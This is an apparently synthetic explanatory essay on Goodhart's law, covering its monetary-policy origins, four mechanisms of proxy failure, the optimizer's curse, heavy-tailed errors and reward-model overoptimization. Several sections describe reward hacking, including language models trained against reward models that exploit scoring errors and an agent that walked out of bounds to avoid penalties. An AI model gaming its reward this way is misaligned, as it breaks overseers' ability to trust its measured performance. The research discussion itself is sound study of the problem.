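# How optimized measures drift from human intentions across a society: the four Goodhart mechanisms

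## Proxies, goals and four ways optimization pulls them apart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and writers on education, medicine, management and machine learning have since adopted it. It applies wherever people want an outcome that is hard to measure and try to improve an easily measured number instead.

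People wear step counters because they care about their health, which depends on many things, most of them hard to track daily. Steps are easy to count, and people who walk more tend to be healthier. Health is the goal (G), the outcome people want. The step count is the proxy (M), the measure they optimize in its place. The proxy gap is the difference between the improvement the proxy indicates and the actual change in the goal. If someone's count doubles and their health improves a little, the gap is modest. If the count doubles because they shook the counter by hand, their health hasn't changed, and the gap is the whole apparent improvement.

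Optimization pressure is how hard a process pushes the proxy up. Someone who starts taking the stairs applies a little. An employer who pays staff by the step applies much more, and so does software that searches millions of options for the highest-scoring one.

Proxies can still be worth using. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth points out that they let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure, and asks under what conditions maximizing one does harm. In one of Neth's examples, the answer depends on the starting point. Suppose people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, so that true value is x + y. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The best mix has both at about 3.32. But beauty is hard to measure, so someone maximizes happiness alone and ends with x at about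 4.25, y at zero and a true value of about 4.25. This is a loss if they started with x and y both at 3, for a true value of 6, but a slight gain if they started with both at 2, for a true value of 4.

Happiness and beauty both start at 2. Happiness can rise to 4 without reducing beauty, which raises true value to 6. After that, every gain in happiness reduces beauty, and true value falls to 4.25. Researchers call this last stage, in which the proxy keeps rising while the goal falls, overoptimization. In a threshold break, which some papers call a phase transition, a small increase in optimization pressure causes a sharp fall in the goal.

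Society-wide drift means that many companies, platforms, hospitals and regulators raise their own proxies at the same time, and the outcomes people want from them get worse while most of the figures look good. The combined harm can matter even if no single institution fails badly. This worry underlies the AI researcher Paul Christiano's scenario of a world that keeps getting better at hitting measurable targets and loses control of everything else.

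### Where the law came from

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Goodhart was then an adviser at the Bank of England, and his first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes what followed. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a particular definition of the money supply) that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain part of the breakdown, but oddly it seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

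At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart commented that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". According to a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography, the comment first appeared in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", one of his two papers in the conference volumes. Goodhart meant it as "a humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited empirical observation.

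Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar view in the same decade by studying how governments evaluate their programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his cases, a schooling experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's remark because it covers damage to the schooling as well as to the score.

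The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audit in British universities. Strathern built on a formulation by Keith Hoskin.

### Four mechanisms, one basketball team

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, argued that the name "Goodhart's law" covers at least four different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats the four more formally. It describes a regulator, meaning anyone who steers a system, who wants states with a high value of the goal G. The regulator does not know G well enough to act on it, so accepts only states whose proxy value M is above a threshold c. Raising c is the simplest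 form of optimization pressure. The paper defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between G and M under optimization. Manheim and Garrabrant expect these effects to matter more as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why they single out AI.

The regulator could also be a basketball coach who wants good players and picks them by height, knowing nothing else about the candidates. Most of the basketball examples below come from MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a short summary of the taxonomy.

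Height really does help in basketball, but it is an imperfect guide. MIRI's comparison is between the best player, who stands only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties, who would probably not be as good. This is regressional Goodhart: choosing by an imperfect proxy also chooses for its errors, so the winner is worse than it looks. In the simplest model M equals G plus random noise. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G and probably also has lucky noise, so G will predictably fall short of M. If ability and noise are independent bell curves of equal width, half of any candidate's lead in the proxy is noise, on average. The coach still gets a better team than by drawing names from a hat, only not as good a team as the heights seemed to promise. (The optimizer's curse, by which the best-looking of many estimates tends to be an overestimate, rests on the same arithmetic.)

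A coach who searched the whole world for height would eventually have found Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11" (2.72 metres). Wadlow grew that tall because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. The problem here is much bigger than noise. It is an example of extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads into conditions where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The regulator may have learnt the relationship from a limited range or simplified it, as when a coach fits a straight line to people of ordinary height and extends it to nine feet. Or a different process may be at work at the extreme, as a disorder was in Wadlow's case. In their simplest model of the second way, the goal G equals the proxy M plus one constant up to some value of M, and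 M plus a different constant beyond it. If the second constant is much lower, G drops suddenly when selection pushes M past that value.

So far the coach has only selected players. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone takes an action that raises the indicator without changing the condition it used to reflect. A reader of Garrabrant's post imagined a college team of the early 1900s that puts all its players in high-heeled shoes because tall people are better at basketball. The players become taller, slower and more prone to foot injuries. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, give the simpler example of someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Causal Goodhart can also occur without a misunderstanding. Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish three versions of it with causal diagrams, describe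 a regulator who places windmills according to a good model of wind speeds. Enough windmills in one area will slow the wind, so the model no longer applies.

Finally, aspiring professionals who know that coaches pick by height might lie about theirs. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims learns the proxy and manipulates it to serve them. Manheim and Garrabrant also model a method that involves no lying. The coach's measure is M = G + X, where G is a candidate's ability and X is whatever makes them taller than that ability warrants. Suppose a players' representative knows the coach's rule and puts forward only clients who have a high X and also pay a high commission. The coach follows the rule using accurate heights and still ends up with a team of players who suit the representative.

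Incentives can also separate a proxy from its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant name this mechanism after a story they treat as possibly apocryphal, in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In this case, the regulator gives the second agent an interest in the proxy by paying for it.

### Telling them apart

The sensible response depends on which mechanism is at work. A coach who faces only the regressional kind should still take the tallest candidate, but expect less. Taking the tallest is dangerous under the extremal kind, so the coach should stop short of the extreme. Keeping the criterion secret may help against candidates who lie, but it does nothing about high heels. Garrabrant's post contains a test for most of these distinctions.

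Causal failure disappears if the coach selects people who are already tall instead of trying to make people taller. An institution could similarly test for it by comparing units that reached a high score on their own with units it pushed to raise their scores. If only the second group does worse on the goal than its scores suggested, the pushing caused the failure.

Whether extremal failure occurs depends on how goal and proxy are jointly distributed. If they follow a joint bell curve (a normal distribution in two dimensions), the same straight-line relationship holds however far out one looks, so regressional failure remains but extremal failure is absent. Garrabrant shows that a small change to this distribution can introduce extremal failure. Suppose that only the points inside some large circle around the average are possible, and that we draw points at random and choose the one with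 the highest M. Drawing more points at first improves both M and G. With enough points, though, the chosen point is at the far edge of the circle, where M is as large as it can be but G is only average, because the boundary now determines G more than the correlation does.

A coach with records of ten thousand ordinary people could not tell the bell curve with a boundary from the one without. Demski and Garrabrant stress this practical difficulty with extremal failure. Weak optimization may show no sign of the proxy breaking down, and the change can then come with little or no warning.

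Adversarial failure requires a second agent that has its own aims and can influence the outcome. This agent need not be a person or exist at the outset. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large and rich enough space is bound to include options that carry out adversarial strategies of their own.

The other mechanisms can still operate when such an agent is present. The same pair of heels is causal Goodhart when the coach hands them out and adversarial Goodhart when a player puts them on before being measured. Similarly, Manheim and Garrabrant treat a teacher altering grades as a causal failure if the teacher is the one optimizing for grades, and an adversarial one if somebody else is. They state that other agents produce Goodhart effects through the earlier mechanisms. The label "adversarial" therefore identifies who broke the proxy, and one of the other three labels is usually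 still needed to explain how.

### What the critics object to

The most direct objections come from a forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, which questions whether the regressional kind belongs in the list. Suppose average ability rises with height over the whole range. A coach who picks by height will miss the best player in the world, but height is still the decent, imperfect guide it was before the coach used it. The correlation has not collapsed, so the case fits neither Goodhart's wording nor Strathern's. The post grants that the correlation usually weakens if one looks only at tall people, but that comes from looking at a narrower range. The post favors keeping the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes unavoidable.

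This seems right as a point about terminology, and Manheim and Garrabrant more or less concede it. They write that nobody had formally laid out the older terms, so their categories "do not match what was originally discussed". But Goodhart's own story gives a reason to keep the regressional kind in view. The central banks chose the aggregate with the best record, and that record was probably due in part to luck. Some of the later decline in its performance would therefore have come even if no bank had acted on it and no borrower had reacted. Control would make the breakdown worst for the chosen targets, but selection alone would also produce some of that pattern.

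The other main complaint is that "adversarial" is too broad. The post's author came to think that the category is good but needs dividing. One proposed division separates rewards whose highest point is in the wrong place from rewards that are only wrong locally. In an example of the local kind, a learning agent that was supposed to navigate a room learnt to walk out of bounds, because ending the episode at zero was better than risking more penalties. Another would set apart cases of corrupted information, such as when executives at the mortgage company Fannie Mae inflated reported earnings because their bonuses depended on them.

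Manheim replied under the post that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial kind as less clear than the others and in need of further work. In a later paper, Manheim argued that all failures among several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This fits the reading that "adversarial" describes who is responsible.

Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the mechanisms "often occur together" but are still worth defining separately. The overlap makes cases hard to classify. One writer on the same forum tried to place people who notice that acting high-status makes others agree with them, and went from adversarial to causal to regressional and back to adversarial. Real institutions will be no easier to sort, and evidence of one mechanism does not rule out the others.

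### Garrabrant's ranking

In the 2017 post, Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four mechanisms and also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever proxy and goal are not exactly the same. He calls adversarial Goodhart the primary mechanism behind the original law. Goodhart's account gives that second claim some support, because he attributes the breakdown partly to people who change their behaviour to meet the target. Unlike the basketball examples, his account also covers the authorities who set the target. They often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation when they see it.

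In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, and he thought most AI did not act in the kind of environment where the problem would arise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton offered a possible example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied reward models, trained models that score AI outputs in place of human judges. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and optimizing against it then yields longer answers that are no better.

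Gao and colleagues present this as a hypothetical and treat causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. Under Garrabrant's test, the label would depend on how the longer answers are obtained. Picking the longest answers from an existing set is selection, so any disappointing result is regressional or extremal. Training a system to write longer answers is an intervention, which can lead to causal Goodhart.

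Demski and Garrabrant later added that, as optimization power increases, the regressional kind tends to appear first, then the causal, the extremal and finally the adversarial. Adversaries come late because existing ones prefer to wait until testing is over to manipulate anything, and a search produces new ones only once it is powerful enough. If this order is right, an institution can carefully measure its proxy gap for years under moderate optimization pressure and learn very little about the failures that would hurt it most. Gao and colleagues similarly cautioned that the regularities they had found might not hold once models could manipulate the proxy, which they judged their 2022 models too weak to do.

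Later sections test this ranking against experiments, field data and case histories, but its first entry already needs a qualification, because the strength of the effect depends on the shape of the errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sorts Goodhart effects by strength instead of mechanism, on the view that Manheim and Garrabrant had separated the cases without fully formalising the problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) takes the plain regressional set-up, in which M is G plus an error. With bell-curve errors the law is very weak, much as Garrabrant supposed. But errors can also have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under the bell curve. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between M and G turns negative among the highest values of M. A coach who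 insisted on the very tallest candidates would then get worse players than one who settled for the merely tall, even if no candidate had gamed the measurement.

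## Theory of choosing the top score among many options

Suppose a firm asks an AI system for a thousand versions of an advertisement, scores each one with a model that predicts sales, and runs the version with the highest score. The only problem is that the model makes errors, since nobody is gaming the score. This is the simplest form of regressional Goodhart. Machine learning researchers call the procedure best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of options, and use it to get better answers from language models. The firm applies more optimization pressure by raising N, and AI has made additional versions very cheap to produce.

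### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option will tend to be too high, because an option is more likely to come top when its error is positive. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and their estimates have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option gets 0.85 less than expected on average. With 30 options, the average shortfall is about 2, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject.

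The curse weakens when some options really are better than others, because the best one is then more likely to get the top score. But it weakens more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published new figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* after a reader found an error in the simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates its value by 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported.

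Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call disciplined skepticism, is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what is already known about options of that kind. This pulls every estimate towards the average, and pulls unreliable ones further. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, with variances A and B respectively, the corrected estimate keeps a fraction A/(A + B) of its original distance from the average.

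The correction can change the firm's choice. Suppose true values average 0 with variance 1. One advertisement gets a score of 4 from a crude scorer whose errors have variance 3, so the correction cuts its score to a quarter, or 1. Another gets 2.5 from a careful test whose errors have variance 0.5, so the correction cuts its score to two thirds, or about 1.7. The firm should run the second advertisement. If the same scorer rates every advertisement equally reliably, the correction lowers the forecast without changing the ranking.

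Statisticians have had this idea more than once. In *The optimizer's curse*, Andrew Gelman (2026) recalls co-writing an article with much the same content a year after Smith and Winkler's. Other researchers cited the article he co-wrote three times in twenty years. Researchers are still developing shrinkage for product tests, and Mudd and colleagues (2026) evaluated a version of it at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*.

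### From ten options to a hundred thousand

To see what happens as N grows, suppose the true value G and the scorer's error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. The score M is their sum. On average, half of any option's score is then luck, as with the basketball coach's candidates.

With 10 options, the winner scores about 2.2 on average and is truly worth 1.1. With 1,000 it scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3, and with 100,000 it scores 6.2 and is worth 3.1. The winner's true value keeps rising, but the overestimate also grows, from 1.1 to 3.1. A manager who budgets from the scores will therefore face larger shortfalls as the number of options grows, even though the firm is right to keep searching. Choosing by G itself would yield options worth about 1.5, 3.2 and 4.4, so choosing by the noisy score gets roughly 71% of the available value at every N. The proxy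 gap widens smoothly here but ever more slowly, because the winner's score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N.

Now suppose the scorer occasionally makes very large mistakes, perhaps because an odd phrase in an advertisement throws off the sales prediction. The probability density of an error of size x is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². This curve has a hump in the middle like the bell curve, but its tails follow a power law. The errors still average 0 and have variance 1, so the correlation between score and true value is still 0.71. However, the averages below are very different from those in the previous case.

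| Options | Winner's score, bell-curve errors | Its true value | Winner's score, heavy-tailed errors | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 38 | 0.1 |

With ten options, the firm could not tell which kind of scorer it had. If the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, the true value of the top-scoring advertisement peaks at about 1.3 with a few dozen options. As more options are added, it falls towards 0, the value of an advertisement picked at random.

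The reason is the most likely way to reach a high score. An option can score 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If both follow bell curves, the even split is about 70 billion times likelier, because extreme values become rarer at an accelerating rate, so two moderately large values are more likely than one very large value. With the heavy-tailed error, the all-error option is nearly 18,000 times likelier than the even split. A very high score is then evidence of a large error and provides almost no information about the advertisement's true value.

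In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results for accepting only options that score above a threshold, assuming that error and true value are independent. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average true value of the accepted options returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although it leaves the chooser no worse off than not searching at all. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential curve and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit as the threshold rises.

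Shrinkage can in principle deal with heavy tails too, if the firm knows their shape. In the example above, an option that scores 2 is worth 1.2 on average, and one that scores 3 is worth 1.5. But an option that scores 6 is worth only 0.8, and one that scores 10 only 0.4. A firm that applied Smith and Winkler's method with the right error curve would therefore choose the option that scores 3 over the one that scores 10. Extra options would eventually stop helping the firm, but they would not hurt it. The harm comes from taking the top score without knowing the shape of the tail, which the firm can't learn from the correlation between score and goal.

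### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang use the same model, M = G + error, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They keep the top fraction of options by M and ask whether M and G still correlate within that group. In the weak form of the law, the correlation falls to about zero, so pushing M higher is useless. In the strong form, it turns negative, so pushing M higher does harm.

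In two of their examples, the goal's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, which have heavier tails than a bell curve but lighter tails than a power law, the average goal value rises as selection tightens and then levels off. With power-law errors, it rises, then falls sharply and settles at the average it would have without selection.

The correlation turns negative because when a large power-law error pushes an option past the threshold, it exceeds the minimum error needed by an average margin proportional to that minimum. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to pass, so among the accepted options, the poor ones tend to have higher scores.

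El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. If the correlation between score and goal across all options is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The smallest fraction the rule supports selecting is about the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few measures of anything people care about come near that.

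The rule is useful as a warning but a poor guide to how far to select. It depends heavily on the tail. With bell-curve errors and a correlation of 0.99, the paper's corresponding estimate is that the score stays informative until one selects roughly one option in 50 billion. Even with heavy tails, the rule can be much too cautious. In the advertising example, the correlation is 0.71 and the formula gives 100%, which means no selection at all. Yet the average true value of the accepted advertisements keeps rising until the firm accepts only about the top 3%. In one of the paper's own examples, both goal and error follow power laws, and the strong effect appears only at about one option in four million, while following the rule would have meant stopping at one in 256.

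That example also shows that a heavy-tailed error need not be harmful, because its effect depends on how its tail compares with the goal's. If the goal has the thicker tail, an extremely high score usually belongs to an extremely good option, and the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers approaches 1. Venture capital may be like this, if the best start-ups are thousands of times better than the median one.

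Correlation is an indirect test, since the firm cares about the value of G. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore add a benign form, in which M and G stop correlating among the top scorers but G still rises to its maximum. The example with two bell curves is benign. The scores hardly help to rank the top handful of 100,000 options, but all of that handful are much better than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi define the other two forms slightly differently from the earlier paper. Weak now means that the average value of G stays below its maximum, and strong means that it falls to its minimum.

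### When the error depends on the quality

So far we have assumed that the scorer is equally unreliable about good and bad options. This assumption makes proofs easier, but it probably rarely holds in practice. For instance, a fraudulent company's accounts are likely to mislead more than an honest company's.

Some kinds of dependence between goal and error do little damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the two jointly follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more than the error, Goodhart's law stays benign however strongly they correlate. The condition on the variances ensures that the score is positively related to the goal before any selection.

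In their other case, dependence between true value and error makes things much worse. True values follow an exponential distribution, so they are never below 0 and average 1. Options with a low true value tend to get large positive errors, and across all options the errors follow a power law. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls toward 0, the worst possible outcome. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. A fairly ordinary option may get a huge error when the tail is heavy, but only a very bad one can when the tail is lighter, so a huge score is then stronger evidence that the option is bad.

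However, this comparison holds the score threshold fixed, and it takes far more options to find one above a given threshold when tails are light. If the firm instead fixes the share of options it accepts, the formulas in the paper imply that a lighter tail is no worse than a heavier one, because accepting one option in a thousand leaves an average true value of about a thousandth with either. This second comparison seems more relevant for a firm deciding how many options to generate.

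Dependence between error and true value can cause the same failure as a heavy tail, even when every distribution is a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which mediocre options, those with true values within one standard deviation of the average, get bell-curve errors with variance 4, and all other options get no error. The scorer is right on average about every kind of option. But an excellent option can reach a high score only through its true value, while a mediocre one can reach it through a large error, and these errors vary more than true value does. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to 0.

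Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found the same mechanism in questions that have right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a few samples the better average decides, and best-of-N picks right answers more often as N grows. With many samples the wider spread decides, and accuracy declines towards zero, which is worse than picking an answer at random. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

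N* = exp( d² / 2s² ),

where d is the difference between the average scores and s the difference between the standard deviations. This formula is very sensitive. If d is 1 and s is 0.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples, but if s is 0.25 it comes at about 3,000. A small mistake in estimating the spread could thus lead an engineer to sample hundreds of times too many answers. Yano and colleagues report that real reward-model scores behaved consistently with the theory, and they propose a way to estimate N* without knowing which answers are right.

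El-Mhamdi and Hoang get the most extreme result by letting the error's tail get thicker as options get worse. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet selecting harder on M lowers the average goal value without limit. An auditor who checked the scorer's bias and typical error separately for good and bad options would not detect the problem.

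### Measuring the tails of reward models

Researchers have measured the relevant tails in any detail only for reward models. Kwa and colleagues were interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which engineers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Engineers usually add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. They hope a model that stays close to the original will not exploit the reward model's errors.

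The paper's central theorem shows that this hope can fail. If rewards are heavy-tailed, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If a model gives its usual answers 99% of the time and otherwise gives answers with rewards above 1,000, its average reward rises by about 10 or more, while almost all of its answers are unchanged. With a heavy tail, moving to rarer answers with even higher rewards reduces the required change in probabilities, and therefore the penalty. If the goal itself has a light tail, the true value of the answers stays about the same.

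This proves that such models exist, but ordinary training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, which could still allow real improvement. They also proved that if error and goal are independent and light-tailed, and the goal is unbounded, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

They then examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly like a bell curve. So did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, though the shape of its scores for random tokens was ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for sequences with high rewards. The sequences they found were extremely improbable and had only modest rewards. Using the best of these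 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 while greatly increasing divergence.

The measured tails were light, yet Gao and colleagues had already seen true quality fall when they optimized hard against reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that quality fell because the independence assumption fails, since answers that exploit the reward model's errors may also be worse. They leave open that a stronger search would find heavier tails, or that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues used differ from open ones. If the independence assumption does fail, light tails offer much less reassurance than the theorems suggest.

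Later measurements mostly agree that the tails of reward scores are light. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a bell curve. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, say that scores from common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

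Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This only appears to contradict the other findings, because they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so no score could grow without limit, and by a heavy tail they mean that many responses score near the maximum. Their results do show that the tail's shape varies a lot from one prompt to the next, so a firm shouldn't assume that one stopping point suits every task.

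All these studies measured the scores M, but the theorems concern the error. Measuring the error requires G, and the nearest available substitute for G is a stronger reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots scores from such a model for four prompts, with 8,192 responses each. All four distributions have a longer tail on the low side. If true quality has the same shape, very bad answers are more common than outstanding ones, and a moderately heavy error tail could be enough for error to mostly determine which answers rank highest.

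The tail of the reward distribution can also change during optimization. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find token sequences, including nonsensical ones, that a reward model scored abnormally highly. With the usual KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier during training, and a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large increases in the probability of particular answers, reduced both effects. A light tail on ordinary text is therefore limited evidence about what an intensive search will find. The failure in such a search is no longer purely regressional, because the optimization has moved into inputs where the reward model's scores have little to do with quality.

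### Profit, satisfaction and safety scores

Nobody has comparable measurements for most of the proxies that companies and regulators use. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of which real applications have heavy tails. The answer will probably differ from one measure to another.

Financial returns have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues note that capping a trading system's reward would avoid the mathematical problem but create a practical one, since the system would have no incentive to limit losses beyond the cap. For a firm choosing strategies by forecast profit, the side the heavy tail is on probably matters most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that when the forecasts are well behaved, a large positive error mostly reflects a disastrous outcome that was not forecast. The danger then depends on whether real disasters are more extreme than real triumphs.

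AI-generated options may have this shape. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of factual errors in open-weight language models, found that error severity is heavy-tailed. Larger models made fewer errors, but a greater share of their errors were extremely severe. These findings are about the options, not any scorer, and matter here only if the scorer misses the severe errors.

Satisfaction ratings usually have a maximum, which keeps scores from growing without limit, but the error can still be large if the rating misses something important. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a company that picks a recommendation algorithm by its users' predicted satisfaction, using a prediction that underestimates how addictive the content is. Predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The algorithm with the highest prediction delivered an actual satisfaction of 986,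 on the simulation's own scale, while the best candidate would have delivered 56,539. The model is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the result as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that the option with the highest predicted score can be a very poor choice even when predictions correlate fairly well with outcomes.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the question cannot be answered in advance for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal as a formula. Without that formula, developers cannot know the tail of the error or find the point where optimization starts to do harm. The paper concludes that they need a principled limit on optimization.

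I think the premise is too strong, since people can often recognize an outcome that they could not have specified. A firm can compare the later sales of advertisements that scored 6 with those that scored 3, and if the 6s sold less, the firm has searched too far. But it takes a great many observed outcomes to learn about errors that occur once in 100,000 options. Sales figures arrive within weeks and in large numbers, whereas the outcomes that would reveal such errors in a safety score are rare accidents.

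## Theory of gradual decline and sudden breaks

If the goal declines gradually as optimization pressure rises, a firm that searches a little too hard loses little, and it can notice the decline and back off. If the goal collapses suddenly, the damage may be done before the firm has any outcomes to look at.

### At most one turn, on one condition

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied this path for best-of-n sampling. Despite its name, their main theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", only limits the shapes the path can take. As n rises, the average true quality of the chosen output either moves in one direction throughout or turns once. This leaves four regimes. Which one occurs depends on how the score relates to true quality at the two ends of the ranking.

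| Regime | True quality as n rises | Near the bottom of the ranking, a higher score means | Near the top, a higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | A better output | A better output |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | A better output | A worse output |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | A worse output | A better output |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | A worse output | A worse output |

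To see where these shapes come from, rank everything the model might produce by proxy score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. The chosen output then has an average true quality of

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the same at every rank when n is 1, and shifts towards the top as n grows. At n = 64, nearly half of it lies in the top 1% of the ranking. If quality rises with rank and then falls, V(n) also rises and then falls as n grows. But if quality starts to fall low in the ranking, V(n) can already be lower at n = 2 than at n = 1.

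The theorem assumes that the outputs are independent draws from a fixed model, that the reward model is also fixed, and that true quality has upper and lower limits. Khalaf and colleagues argue that the limits are reasonable because human ratings use finite scales.

These assumptions are not enough, however. Suppose the outputs in the bottom half of the ranking are all bad, those from there to the 99th percentile are good, those from the 99th to the 99.99th are bad, and the top 0.01% are good. True quality then changes direction twice as the number of outputs grows. The highest-ranked of 6 outputs is good 93% of the time, the highest-ranked of 500 less than 6% of the time, and the highest-ranked of 50,000 over 99% of the time.

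*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that V(n) never has more turns than Q(u), so V(n) is guaranteed a single turn only if quality turns at most once along the ranking. If quality rises along the ranking and then falls, a firm can stop at the first n where one more output brings no gain, because no larger n will do better. The single-turn condition can hold for every task and still fail for the average, because the combined curve may have several turns if the easy tasks peak early and the hard ones late.

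For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues derive the same four shapes from how the two compete for the top score. Accuracy improves at first if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time.

The formula for V(n) also limits how abruptly best-of-n sampling can fail. Whatever the shape of Q, doubling n can lower average true quality by at most a quarter of the difference between the best and worst possible outputs. In the worst case, the share of chosen outputs that are good falls from a half at n to a quarter at 2n. That is a serious loss, but a firm that doubles n one step at a time and checks the results after each step would notice the decline before quality collapsed.

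Real reward models show several of the regimes. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the responses in the top eighth by score were worse than average. With one of these six models, correctness peaked at two responses and had fallen by about 6 percentage points at 32. With three others, correctness fell from the second response onwards.

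### Imperfect proxies that cause no decline

Not every flaw in a proxy eventually hurts the goal, although the word "inevitability" suggests otherwise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that equals true quality plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so picking the top score never does harm, however large n gets.

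One could object that a constant error hardly counts as an imperfection. Gui and colleagues have a stronger case, in which the proxy equals true quality plus an independent bell-curve error, so that it often ranks outputs wrongly. They show that the average true quality of outputs with score s changes with s at a rate of

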